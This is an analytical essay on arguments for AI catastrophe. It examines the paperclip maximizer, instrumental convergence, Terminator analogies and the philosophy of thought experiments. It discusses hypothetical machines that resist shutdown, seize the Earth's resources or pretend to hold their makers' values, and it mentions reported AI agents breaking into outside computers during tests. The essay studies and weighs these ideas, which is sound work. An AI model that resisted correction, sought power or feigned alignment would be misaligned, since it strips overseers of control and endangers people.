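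Yudkowsky's version avoids the complaint about builders because its company is trying to make something useful and safe. Its weakness is that it requires training to produce a stable goal with no natural limit, which the system will pursue however much that harms people. Whether training does that is an engineering question, and it can't be settled with a story about paperclips. Some people who share Yudkowsky's worry concede that current language models aren't like this, but they predict that future ones will be, because systems that choose actions for their consequences get more done.

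The objection most weakens the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, since the goals of a system trained on human text are unlikely to resemble a random draw. It does not refute the modest reading, which is not a prediction about what companies would build. Stating an objective completely is also still difficult, but today's chatbots usually work out what a clumsy request means, so the story about the literal-minded servant has become less convincing.

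Instrumental convergence is a harder case. The May 2025 AI Frontiers essay says that the behaviour of language models "seems to refute" concerns about it, which goes too far. Even a system that isn't a maximizer, and only needs to finish a report by Friday, has some reason to acquire more computing time. The thesis gives little reason to worry about a program that answers a question and stops, but more reason to worry about systems that carry out long tasks and learn from whether they succeed. The essay shares that worry about newer training methods. In 2026 developers reported that AI agents had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests, which makes the essay's picture of harmless imitators look dated.

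The essay also describes co-author Peter Salib's argument against the idea that AIs will rapidly improve themselves. An AI couldn't be sure that a more powerful successor would share its goals, so it might prefer not to build one. The argument is clever, but it assumes that the AI wants to protect its present goals, which is one of the main claims of instrumental convergence, so anyone who uses it has to accept that claim.

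A humanlike machine isn't necessarily safe either. An essay in AI Frontiers notes that people fight wars over scarce resources, and it predicts that AIs and humans will compete in the same way. It suggests giving sufficiently capable AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have more to gain from cooperating. Whether or not that remedy would work, the danger it addresses doesn't involve a maximizer.

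### Sounding like a film

A war against machines makes a good plot whether or not AI is dangerous. Some people dismiss AI risk because it sounds like a film, which is as much a mistake as accepting it because a film was frightening.

A sceptic could reply that the resemblance is weak evidence that people got the idea from films rather than from studying the subject. That seems fair. Suppose the resemblance is only four-fifths as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Someone who put the probability of the danger at 10% should then lower it to about 8%. The adjustment is small, and someone who has examined the premises herself has less reason to make it, because she no longer relies on how other people got the idea.

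Asteroid films show that a risk can resemble a movie plot and still be real. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* are not especially realistic, but asteroids do hit planets. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that these films drew wide public attention around the time that work on asteroid defense won political support. People had also recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so that support can't be credited to the films alone.

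The astronomer Martin Rees worried about the opposite effect, that with so many Hollywood disasters around, "it may be hard to persuade the wide public that real catastrophes could arise". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this remark and treats such communication problems as a risk in their own right, because people who can't discuss a danger sensibly may fail to prevent it. It also mentions an argument that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, the public would hear a calmer opinion than the researchers hold and might take it as a reason not to worry. Rees and Ord were both giving opinions about how audiences react, which neither had measured.

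### Should advocates stop disowning *The Terminator*?

Most prominent advocates reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious robots "a cartoon fear", and Yudkowsky complained about journalists who illustrate every article with a picture of the Terminator.

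A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who goes by skluug thinks critics who dismiss AI risk as the hateful robot of *The Terminator* are wrong about the film. Skynet, its military network, doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. skluug sees this as instrumental convergence, and suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

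Skynet is an imperfect example of instrumental convergence, according to which a machine will protect itself for the sake of some *other* goal. No other goal is given in the dialogue that skluug quotes, so Skynet might simply value its own survival. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better example because it turns on the crew when their plan to disconnect it seems to threaten the mission.

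In one respect, though, *The Terminator* is closer to Yudkowsky's worry than most paperclip stories are. Skynet's operators never ordered it to exterminate humanity, and wording their orders better wouldn't have stopped it.

skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Those claims make the film's plot work and also make the danger worth taking seriously. An advocate who tells an audience that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines killing everyone, will leave people confused or suspicious. skluug also calls the denial dishonest. On this view, advocates reject the comparison because people find the film silly, and they don't want to look silly themselves.

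The time-travelling assassin is a weak objection to comparing AI risk with *Terminator*, since people who ask about the film don't want to know about time travel. A more serious objection is that the humans in the film have a fair chance of winning, while a superintelligence might leave real humans none. skluug accepts this but says AI risk should then be described honestly as "worse than Terminator".

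The film also shows a single system turning on humanity all at once. Some researchers expect a more gradual disaster, in which people come to depend on many AI systems that slowly stop serving them. A Vox article by Dylan Matthews used two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*. But Matthews took "influence" in one of them to mean persuasion, whereas Christiano meant power in general, including control of the military. Matthews also wrongly described Skynet as a machine built to slaughter people, and he apparently admitted in a reply to skluug that he hadn't seen the film in a while. These mistakes weaken his argument, but Christiano's other scenario still doesn't resemble the film.

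A further objection, which skluug doesn't discuss, is that viewers could easily conclude that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious, because Skynet attacks soon after becoming "self aware". Someone who is sure that machines will never be conscious might therefore dismiss the argument from goals and power, even though it doesn't depend on consciousness.

The charge of dishonesty is fair against an advocate who denies a likeness he privately sees, but not against one who says the film is right about machines resisting shutdown and wrong about how the fight would go. That answer is accurate and takes only a few seconds to say. Whether it persuades people better than a flat yes or no is unknown, and skluug, who claims no relevant expertise, offers no data on it.

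### Do vivid cases cause the dismissal?

Two recent publications criticize the way people talk about AI catastrophe, and both could seem to show that vivid cases backfire. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024, found 233 records, and removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper.

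The reviewers found a "fragmented discourse characterized by bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Many papers compared machines with people and treated progress in AI as a contest between them. A "considerable proportion" linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. One paper claims that an AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Calculations of the date or probability of disaster were "very widespread", and the reviewers think these numbers make guesses look precise. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends.

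Bareis and colleagues find that reading human psychology into machines, the error Bostrom introduced the paperclip example to correct, is common in peer-reviewed journals as well as in films. But they report their results as "many" papers or "some", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether "considerable" means a fifth of the papers or half. They also point out that the databases miss much of the debate, which takes place largely in books and blogs.

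Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They say that AI catastrophes are better described as "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than as plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. Their review shows that most of these papers ignored practical constraints. To show that those constraints make catastrophe implausible, they would have to examine the constraints, as one paper in their sample does when it argues that hardware progress is slowing. Otherwise their reasoning is close to that of people who laugh at the paperclip scenario and treat bad arguments for a danger as a reason to think the danger doesn't exist.

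The reviewers didn't study audiences, so their review offers no evidence that vivid cases cause dismissal. They believe the opposite, and complain that vivid cases persuade people without evidence. They describe AI catastrophe as a "highly emotional and dramatic plot" that attracts the attention of journalists and politicians, and they worry that it attracts too much.

Trippenbach and colleagues have the opposite worry, that messages about extinction don't move people enough. Their paper is a joint work of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, and the agency Blue State. They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in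 every demographic group.

That is a good reason for campaigners to talk about jobs, but it doesn't show that anyone found extinction cartoonish. The test compared messages about different subjects, and a study of caricature would need to compare a vivid and a plain message about the same subject. A dry paragraph about extinction might have done as badly as a story about paperclips. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest explanations that don't involve ridicule: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. Mobilization is also different from belief, since someone can accept that a danger is real and still do nothing about it.

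The experiments on AI texts give the complaint little support. None of them found that an alarming text made readers less worried about catastrophe on average, although an average could hide a minority who were put off. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed raised its median estimate of the risk from 50% to 70% after an hour-long talk on a book full of parables about extinction. But people who think the idea is ridiculous don't usually go to such talks, and 93% of the respondents already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so the survey could hardly have detected a backlash.

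A proper test would give all participants the same premises, accompanied by the paperclip story, a comparison to *The Terminator*, a denial of that comparison, or no example. Researchers should ask participants both how likely the catastrophe is and whether the argument deserves serious consideration. Someone might find the argument laughable yet put the probability at 1% both before and after reading it, and a survey that measured only probabilities would not detect that reaction.

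## Whether a thought experiment is more than a disguised argument

A reader who finds the paperclip story silly can ask for the argument behind it, stated as premises and a conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether that version would leave out anything besides the entertainment. They have mostly debated this about physics, where thought experiments have a distinguished history, but the question applies to AI hypotheticals too. In both fields, a writer describes a situation that nobody has observed, and readers work out what would happen in it.

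### Norton's deflationary view

In *On Thought Experiments*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2004) asks how anyone could learn about nature just by imagining it. He answers that thought experiments in science are "just ordinary argumentation, disguised in some vivid picturesque or narrative form". Whatever a physicist learns from one comes from premises she already accepted, some of them unstated, and from reasoning that passes their truth or probability on to the conclusion. Norton accepts that the picturesque form has "special rhetorical powers", but he sets them aside to focus on evidential force.

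Norton's *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* argues first that we can rebuild any thought experiment as an argument, and should believe its result only as far as that argument supports it. It also makes a psychological claim, that people who perform a thought experiment are just working through an argument, usually an abbreviated one. Norton counts informal and inductive reasoning as argument, as well as strict deduction. Someone could accept the first claim and wait for psychologists to test the second.

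Norton shows how a thought experiment can be rewritten as an argument, using one of Einstein's as an example. Einstein imagined measuring a spinning disk with short rods. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink along their direction of motion. Rods laid along the rim point the way they are moving, so they shrink, and more of them fit around the disk. Rods laid from the centre to the rim move sideways and keep their length. The measured circumference is therefore more than π times the diameter, which Euclid's geometry doesn't allow. Norton writes this out as four premises and two conclusions, which leave out almost nothing from the original.

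Norton's main reason for the view is empiricism, the doctrine that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Someone who is only thinking has no new experience, so she can only transform what she already knows, and argument is the only way Norton knows to do that while preserving truth. He also reports that he has never found a scientific thought experiment that he couldn't rebuild as an argument, though a single one would refute him. He compares thought experiments to an oracle that nobody would credit with special powers, because its predictions never go beyond what people could infer from ordinary experience.

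Another of Norton's reasons, which doesn't depend on empiricism, is that some thought experiments come in pairs with opposite results. In one, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downward each second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. A rotor with twice the radius sweeps four times the area, so at the same rate of rotation it would move a mass of 4*m*. Halving the rate of rotation reduces the mass to 2*m* and the speed of the air to *v*/2, so the lift is 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*, as before. Repeating these two steps endlessly gives an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. In the other thought experiment, the rotor is stationary from the start. A stationary rotor produces no lift at any size, so doubling its radius endlessly gives an infinitely large rotor that produces no lift.

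Picturing each rotor clearly would not help anyone choose between these results. Norton blames the hidden premise that endlessly doubling the turning rotor leads to something physically possible, but lift requires a current of air, and there is none at the limit.

People can tell good thought experiments from bad ones by reading them. Norton infers from this that the good ones must have a recognizable structure that stays the same when the details change. Einstein's elevator could be wood, steel or brass, and Bostrom's paperclips could be grains of sand. If a story fails the opposite-story test, a reader following Norton's method would look for the faulty premise.

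Norton also explains why careful description doesn't help. He imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor, with a "shiny brass" meter showing electricity left over. However much detail he adds, the device still violates the conservation of energy. A novelist could describe an AI's seizure of power in as much detail, and the description would be no better as evidence that it could happen.

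### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster than lighter ones. Galileo imagined tying a light ball to a heavy one. Suppose the heavy ball falls at a speed of 8 on its own and the light ball at 4. The light ball should slow the heavy one down, so the pair should fall at less than 8. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should also fall at more than 8. Aristotle's theory therefore contradicts itself.

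In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown argues that Galileo did more than refute Aristotle. The contradiction in Aristotle's theory disappears if all objects fall at the same speed, and Brown thinks this answer is then obvious. He calls it knowledge of nature that doesn't come from observation, because Galileo had no new data when he moved from Aristotle's theory to his own. Galileo's theory isn't a truth of logic either, because objects might have fallen according to their colour, with red ones faster than blue. His reasoning would fail in such a world, since tying two red balls together doesn't make a redder ball.

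Brown thinks a few thought experiments let people perceive a law of nature directly with the mind's eye, much as some mathematicians think they perceive numbers and sets. He accepts that this perception can be mistaken.

In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), Tamar Gendler argues, without relying on a special kind of perception, that reasoning about a particular imagined case can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. A contradiction shows that some belief is false, but not which one. A stubborn Aristotelian could keep believing that heavier objects fall faster by insisting that two balls tied with string don't count as one heavier object. Someone who pictures the tied balls and asks what she would expect to see will find that excuse hard to take seriously.

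*Thought experiments rethought* (Gendler, 2004) compares thought experiments to observation. A mental image can play a crucial part in producing a belief, and the belief may be justified if that way of forming beliefs is reliable enough in the context.

Norton agrees that thought experiments can expose faults in people's concepts, but he says arguments can too. Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves is plainly an argument, and it forced mathematicians to change their idea of a set.

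He also doubts that imagination picks out the right belief to give up. Suppose someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size, and the rod then drifts towards the slot at an angle. To an observer on the plate, the moving rod shrinks and passes through easily. To an observer on the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so the rod can't get through. The mistake is to assume that the rod and slot look parallel to both observers. Picturing the scene makes that assumption so natural that most people would blame relativity instead and conclude that the shrinking isn't real.

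Norton, quoted in El Skaf's *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (2018), accepts that Galileo's thought experiment refutes Aristotle by ordinary deduction. The further step, to the law that all objects fall at the same speed, needs a hidden assumption that an object's speed depends only on its weight. Norton says that without this assumption the step looks like "a clumsy fudge or a stumble". Lead might fall faster than wood, for instance, even if all lead balls fell together. The assumption also fails in air, where, as Brown himself notes, a cannonball will land before a musket ball.

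El Skaf's history of the case also counts against Brown. Galileo limited the example to balls of the same material, a detail that most philosophers leave out. He first used it around 1590 to support a theory in which objects of denser material fall faster, then again in 1638 to support one that contradicts it. If picturing the tied balls had let him see the law of falling bodies, he would hardly have missed it for almost fifty years. The history is less of a problem for Gendler, who says the case shows only that speed doesn't depend on weight.

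Brown also objects that rebuilding a thought experiment as an argument doesn't show that it was one. People judge which of two people is bigger by looking. A scientist who got the same answers by counting molecules wouldn't have shown that everyone else counts molecules too. His other example is a picture that proves 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2. It shows a staircase of squares, one square high in the first column and *n* high in the last. A diagonal line leaves half of an *n*-by-*n* square below it and *n* half-squares above it. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see the usual proof in this picture, about half say yes and half say no.

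This is a reasonable objection to Norton's claim about psychology, but it does little to weaken his claim about justification. Anyone who explains why the picture works, by adding the half-squares to the large triangle, has given an argument, even though it isn't the usual proof. Camilleri (2014) suggests a compromise in which people develop an argument as they work through the case, and doing this well takes skill in judging which assumptions matter. People may well find the premises through imagination, but they still need a reason to believe them.

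### Intuition pumps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a thought experiment built to draw out a particular intuition an *intuition pump*. He says people often abuse them, though seldom on purpose. His test is to vary each detail of the story, like turning the knobs on a device, and see whether the intuition survives.

Dennett tried this on Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a red tomato, most readers feel that she learns what red looks like. Jackson took this to show that there is more to experience than physical facts. In Dennett's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes, the first coloured thing she sees is a bright blue banana. Mary protests that someone is tricking her, because bananas are yellow,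 and says she can tell because she knows all the physical facts.

People resist Dennett's conclusion more than Jackson's, according to the encyclopedia. But his version raises the doubt that readers of the original may have pictured someone who knows a great deal about colour, which is much easier than picturing someone who knows everything about it. Readers who try to imagine a superintelligence could make the same mistake and picture a very clever person.

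Paul Thagard is more hostile to intuition pumps. In *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014), he accepts that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses and reveal flaws in theories, but objects to using them as evidence that a hypothesis is true. He thinks evidence should be reliable, repeatable and causally connected to what it is about, and that intuitions are brain processes poorly suited to providing such evidence.

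Falling balls and superintelligent machines differ most in their causal connection to our intuitions. Galileo had seen things fall all his life, and those experiences shaped what he expected of two balls tied together, but no superintelligence has shaped anyone's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers sceptics by saying that knowledge without any intuitions seems impossible. It adds that Galileo used everyday concepts to argue that a passenger below deck can't tell a smoothly sailing ship from one in port, and that this result is still part of physics. The example is a good defense of intuitions about ships, but many people had sailed in ships, so it gives less support to intuitions about superintelligence.

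Thagard's criticism doesn't apply to a thought experiment that gets all its support from its premises, because then nobody is using an intuition as evidence. Whether this is true of the paperclip maximizer depends on what its premises are and what supports them.

### The paperclip maximizer as a list of premises

Norton's method gives something like this:

1. A machine has one final goal, which is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. (The story supports only the claim that such a machine is possible.)
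2. The machine always takes the action that it expects to produce the most paperclips. (Part of the definition of the machine.)
3. It is capable enough to take control of the Earth's resources. (Assumed.)
4. Its goal stays the same as it becomes more capable. (Assumed.)
5. No person, government or other machine stops it. (Assumed.)
6. It expects more paperclips if it uses the matter in people, and in the things that keep them alive, than if it leaves people alone. (Partly ordinary knowledge and partly assumed.)
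7. So the machine uses that matter, and everyone dies. (From 1 to 6.)

The reasoning is sound enough, but its conclusion is only about the imagined machine. To conclude that AI will destroy humanity, someone would have to add the premise that people will build this machine, or another whose goal has the same effect, and the story gives no reason to believe that.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would fill in the missing premise differently, Bostrom with programmers who botch the design and Yudkowsky with an accident of training. Critics of Norton object that if one thought experiment corresponds to two arguments, as it seems to here, it can't be identical to either. Faced with a similar example from physics, Norton replied that there are really two thought experiments that look alike. His reply fits the paperclip maximizer well, because people who argue about it often have different machines in mind.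 They would see this if they wrote down the missing premise.

Bostrom supports premise 4 by arguing that the machine would judge any new goal by its present one. This argument is about agents in general, so its strength doesn't depend on the paperclip example.

### Changing one premise at a time

Dennett's test shows which parts of the case matter. The outcome is the same if the machine makes staples instead of paperclips. But if "as many as possible" is replaced with a thousand paperclips made from the wire in one storeroom, and the machine stops after a reasonable effort, it has no use for the rest of the Earth. The disaster depends on a goal, or a way of pursuing it, that has no natural stopping point.

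Suppose the machine is only as capable as a good factory manager. It still wouldn't behave like one, though most readers would probably expect it to. Say it could make a billion paperclips a year for fifty years by doing its job, or 50 billion in all. If it took over the world, it could turn the Earth into roughly 6 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. Even if failure meant it would never make another paperclip, trying would be worthwhile if the chance of success were better than 50 billion divided by 6 × 10²⁷, or about 1 in 10¹⁷.

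A weak machine that expected to grow stronger would do better to wait before revolting, but one that expected its owners to replace it next month would revolt at once and almost certainly fail. People who built many weak maximizers might therefore see some failed revolts before a strong maximizer arrived, and could learn from them. The usual story has no such warnings, because its machine either starts out overwhelmingly powerful or knows that it soon will be.

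The machine's goal can change without changing the conclusion, as long as it never becomes one that lets people survive. If the machine switches from paperclips to staples and later to grains of sand, people still die. The obvious way for the goal to become one that spares them is for the machine's makers to correct it, so the conclusion depends on whether the machine is capable enough to stop them.

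Suppose there is another machine, equally powerful, that protects people. The two might fight or divide the Earth between them, and the story gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. This variation also shows that premises 3 and 5 overlap, because whether a machine is capable enough to take over the world depends on what tries to stop it. A critic who gave each of these premises a 50% chance and multiplied to get 25% would be counting much the same doubt twice.

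Premise 6 also depends on what the machine can do. Until it can run mines and power stations by itself, it will make more paperclips if it keeps the miners and engineers alive.

In the paperclip story, the disaster would still happen if the machine made something other than paperclips, but not if it were weaker than its opponents. Readers who find the ending inevitable are mostly responding to a power that the storyteller gave the machine. Physicists make stipulations too. Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies assumes that two balls can be tied together, which nobody doubts, but people who disagree about AI risk disagree precisely about whether a machine could gain that kind of power.

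The list of premises is duller than the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the objection that a thought experiment loses its typical force when rewritten as an argument, and Norton admits that the argument may be harder to follow. Someone who understood the story but got lost in the list would have less reason to accept the conclusion after reading the list. Norton could agree, since a good teacher can also make a proof easier to follow, but the teaching isn't part of what makes the theorem true. The list does make it easier to notice and dispute the premise that "no person, government or other machine stops it", which a reader of the story could easily miss.

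### Imagining minds unlike ours

If Norton is right, the story only makes its premises more persuasive. Picturing the case could also justify some of them if Gendler is right, but only where people's imagination is reliable.

The physicist Ernst Mach believed that some thought experiments are reliable because people absorb "instinctive knowledge" from experience without putting it into words. One of his favourite examples is a chain draped over a wedge with two frictionless slopes. It isn't obvious whether the chain will slide. But if someone joins the ends with extra links that hang below the wedge, the chain clearly has to stay still, because otherwise it would go round forever. People know from a lifetime among ordinary objects that this doesn't happen.

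People have instinctive knowledge of minds too, but it comes almost entirely from human ones. They often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position, which works because other people are a lot like them. Bostrom invented the paperclip machine as an example of a mind that is not like ours. One reader imagines being the machine and feels sure that it would eventually see how pointless paperclips are, while another feels just as sure that it wouldn't. Like the people with the two infinite rotors, they can't settle the matter by imagining the machine more vividly. Bostrom's argument about how an agent judges a new goal settles it, at least for a machine that fits his definition.

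In her work on personal identity, the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes rejected every thought experiment that treats a computer as a person. She complained that cases about identity often leave out the background facts readers need to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that her standards are too strict, since physicists can learn a lot by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. But physicists can work out the answer with equations, so they don't have to rely on intuition.

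The same is true of a machine that maximizes a known score. Intuition suggested that the weak paperclip machine would behave like a factory manager, but a short calculation showed that it would gamble everything on odds of 1 in 10¹⁷. If a machine's goals come from training on human text, nobody has equations that reliably predict them, and nobody has observed a superintelligent version. So imagination is either unnecessary or unreliable for predicting most of what the machine does in these stories.

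A thought experiment can still be useful. Stuart, a philosopher of science, describes a case from space science in which researchers deliberately imagined things that broke with reality. They dropped the constraints they were least sure of first, and continued until they found a plausible solution. Thagard would not object to this, because they were using imagination to find an idea. People can also train their intuitions. Someone who predicts what a language model will do, checks, and repeats this hundreds of times may become a good judge of that model, though her judgment may not be as good for a far more capable system.

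Gendler's condition is easiest to meet for the human characters. Most adults have known a manager who ignored a warning because the product was selling well. If a story shows a company's engineers noticing something odd about their machine and carrying on regardless, picturing the scene may give readers some reason to think that real engineers would do the same. However, readers may be more likely to remember warnings that managers ignored than warnings that managers heeded. The scene lends a little support to the premise that nobody stops the machine, because it helps readers judge whether people would try to stop it in time. It doesn't help them judge whether those people would succeed.

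## What a vivid case can show that abstract premises do not

Someone who agrees with Norton that a story adds no evidence can still think stories help people reason. A reader may accept every premise about AI without noticing what the premises imply together. Defenders of the paperclip maximizer and similar cases say these cases help in several ways, and each claim needs its own argument. For instance, a case that refutes a general claim may be useless for predicting what engineers will build.

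### A counterexample to "intelligence brings good values"

The paperclip maximizer looks like a counterexample to the belief that any machine clever enough to take over the world would also be too wise to want to. A reader who thinks the machine would eventually see that paperclips are pointless has to say what it would need to learn to reach that conclusion, since it already knows that people find them pointless.

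However, an impossible thing can have an ordinary description. A village barber who shaves all the men who don't shave themselves, and no others, sounds unremarkable, but he can't exist because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Nobody has found a similar contradiction in the paperclip maximizer in more than twenty years of argument, which is a fairly good reason to think there isn't one. Real cases of brilliant criminals also show that human intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, though someone could reply that a far greater intelligence would be different.

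Even if such a mind is possible, people may never build one. In a 2019 book, Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is given the task of curing cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this example assumes a superintelligence with a primitive understanding of instructions. He gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, explaining that its purpose would be to save lives.

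That answer is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do. As Thorstad himself notes, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) makes a similar point about values that a machine learns from examples. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single thing out of a machine's values could ruin the future. A machine with no dislike of boredom, for instance, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but an AI that has learned to draw faces from photographs almost never does. If machines learn values as well as they learn faces, their mistakes may be too small to matter. Grace makes an important exception for a machine that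 understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its makers want, because its real goal could be almost anything.

Researchers have produced some real programs with unwanted goals. One learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers later put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This shows that a program can have an unwanted goal, but the program is far too simple to refute a claim about highly intelligent systems.

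### The same means for different goals

One hypothetical machine makes as many paperclips as it can, another collects as many stamps as it can, and a third proves as many theorems as it can. The first needs steel, the second paper and the third computers, but all three need electricity, would achieve less if someone switched them off, and could use the land that people live on. From these examples, most readers could predict that the same would be true of a machine that counts grains of sand.

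A definition of instrumental convergence fits in one sentence, but someone who has worked through three examples has checked the definition and can apply it to a fourth. A single example also encourages the mistake of thinking that the danger comes from something odd about paperclips, and the other examples correct it.

But all three goals contain the words "as many as it can", and a different choice of examples would have broken the pattern. Russell famously said that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that survival is useful to this robot only for as long as it takes to fetch a coffee. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge list of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot gets the house tidy but never looks for new ways to make it tidier, and it does nothing to protect itself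 unless one of its rules covers the off switch.

Grace thinks so many goals are deadly because of *utility maximization*, which means always taking the action that scores highest on one consistent measure. Limiting the goal doesn't prevent this. Bostrom's machine with a target of a million paperclips would keep recounting them to maximize its chance of having succeeded. Grace doubts that companies would want full maximizers. If maximizers are hard to use without causing damage, customers have a reason to prefer less extreme systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

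Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. One is that certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the other is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that they will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The stories about machines that make paperclips, collect stamps or prove theorems show that power is useful, but the machines seize it only because the storyteller gave each of them only one goal.

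Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the pattern more rigorously with a theorem that counts possible goals. In a simplified version, a machine can either let someone switch it off permanently or enter a room where it can stay in any of nine states. It ends up in whichever of the ten states, including off, it ranks highest. If every ranking is equally likely, off comes first in only one out of ten, so the machine avoids being switched off under 90% of the possible rankings.

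Thorstad replies with an example he calls Dreamland, in which engineers replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the room still has nine states and Dreamland has 90 of the total 99, then by the same reasoning about 91% of machines will choose to go to Dreamland. Either the danger has an absurdly easy solution, or counting states is a bad way to predict what a machine will do. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion, because a sophisticated machine would probably treat different ways of counting sheep as much the same.

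Thorstad's other example is a man who could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, but that doesn't make him 75% likely to commit one, because the likelihood depends on his upbringing and character. Similarly, inventing more deadly goals for a hypothetical machine doesn't make a real one more likely to have them. The comparison assumes that training gives a machine something like a decent upbringing, which people who worry about AI doubt.

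Instrumental convergence may still help predict how some machines will behave. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim contains some truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The paperclip maximizer is such an agent, so its behaviour is a poor guide to that of weaker ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the thesis but concedes that a prediction requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

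A fairer set of examples would include the coffee robot and the rule-following cleaner alongside the paperclip maximizer, so that readers learn both how the pattern works and where it no longer applies.

### Paperclips as a frictionless plane

Scientists often simplify a problem by assuming something they know to be false, which philosophers call *idealization*. Galileo imagined a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped track and up the other. With no friction or air resistance, it would climb to the height it started from. If the far side is less steep, the ball has to travel further to reach that height, and if the far side is flat, the ball never reaches it and keeps rolling for ever. Galileo concluded that a moving object needs no force to keep it moving.

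Defenders of the paperclip maximizer can say that its silly goal works in the same way. If the machine were a weapon, readers would blame the disaster on its hostile purpose. Few people have strong feelings about paperclips, so readers have to look elsewhere for the cause.

An idealization is legitimate if its result still holds, at least roughly, when someone puts back what it left out. Galileo's frictionless ball meets this condition. A real ball that starts at a height of one metre and loses 10% of its energy on the way will climb to 90 centimetres, and one that loses only 1% will climb to 99. The less friction there is, the closer a real ball comes to regaining its starting height, as the imaginary one does.

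The danger in the paperclip case doesn't depend on malice, because people die whether or not the machine hates them. It doesn't depend on the goal being silly either, since a maximizer with a respectable goal, such as curing cancer, could be just as deadly.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* runs a version of the test for power. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, leaving a machine that just thinks faster, remembers more and plans better than people. The essay concludes that this machine could do very little in seventeenth-century London and would be dangerous only in a world like today's, where almost anyone can rent computers and people often deal with strangers online.

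But to keep things simple, the essay also gives its machine the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. It therefore shows that a machine with more ordinary powers could be dangerous if it had a terrible goal, but not whether a machine with an ordinary goal would be dangerous.

Concern for people is the hardest feature to restore because, unlike friction, it doesn't have a gradual effect. Suppose that the machine has to choose between leaving the Earth to humanity and turning it into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. If it values human survival at half that many paperclips, everyone dies, just as they would if it didn't care about people at all, but if it values survival at twice that many, everyone lives. Near the point where it values both options equally, a small change in its concern for people determines whether they survive. Thorstad points out that a machine that slightly overvalues green tea would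 also have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to worry about it. The paperclip story describes a machine with no concern for people, so readers can't learn from it whether a machine with some concern would spare them.

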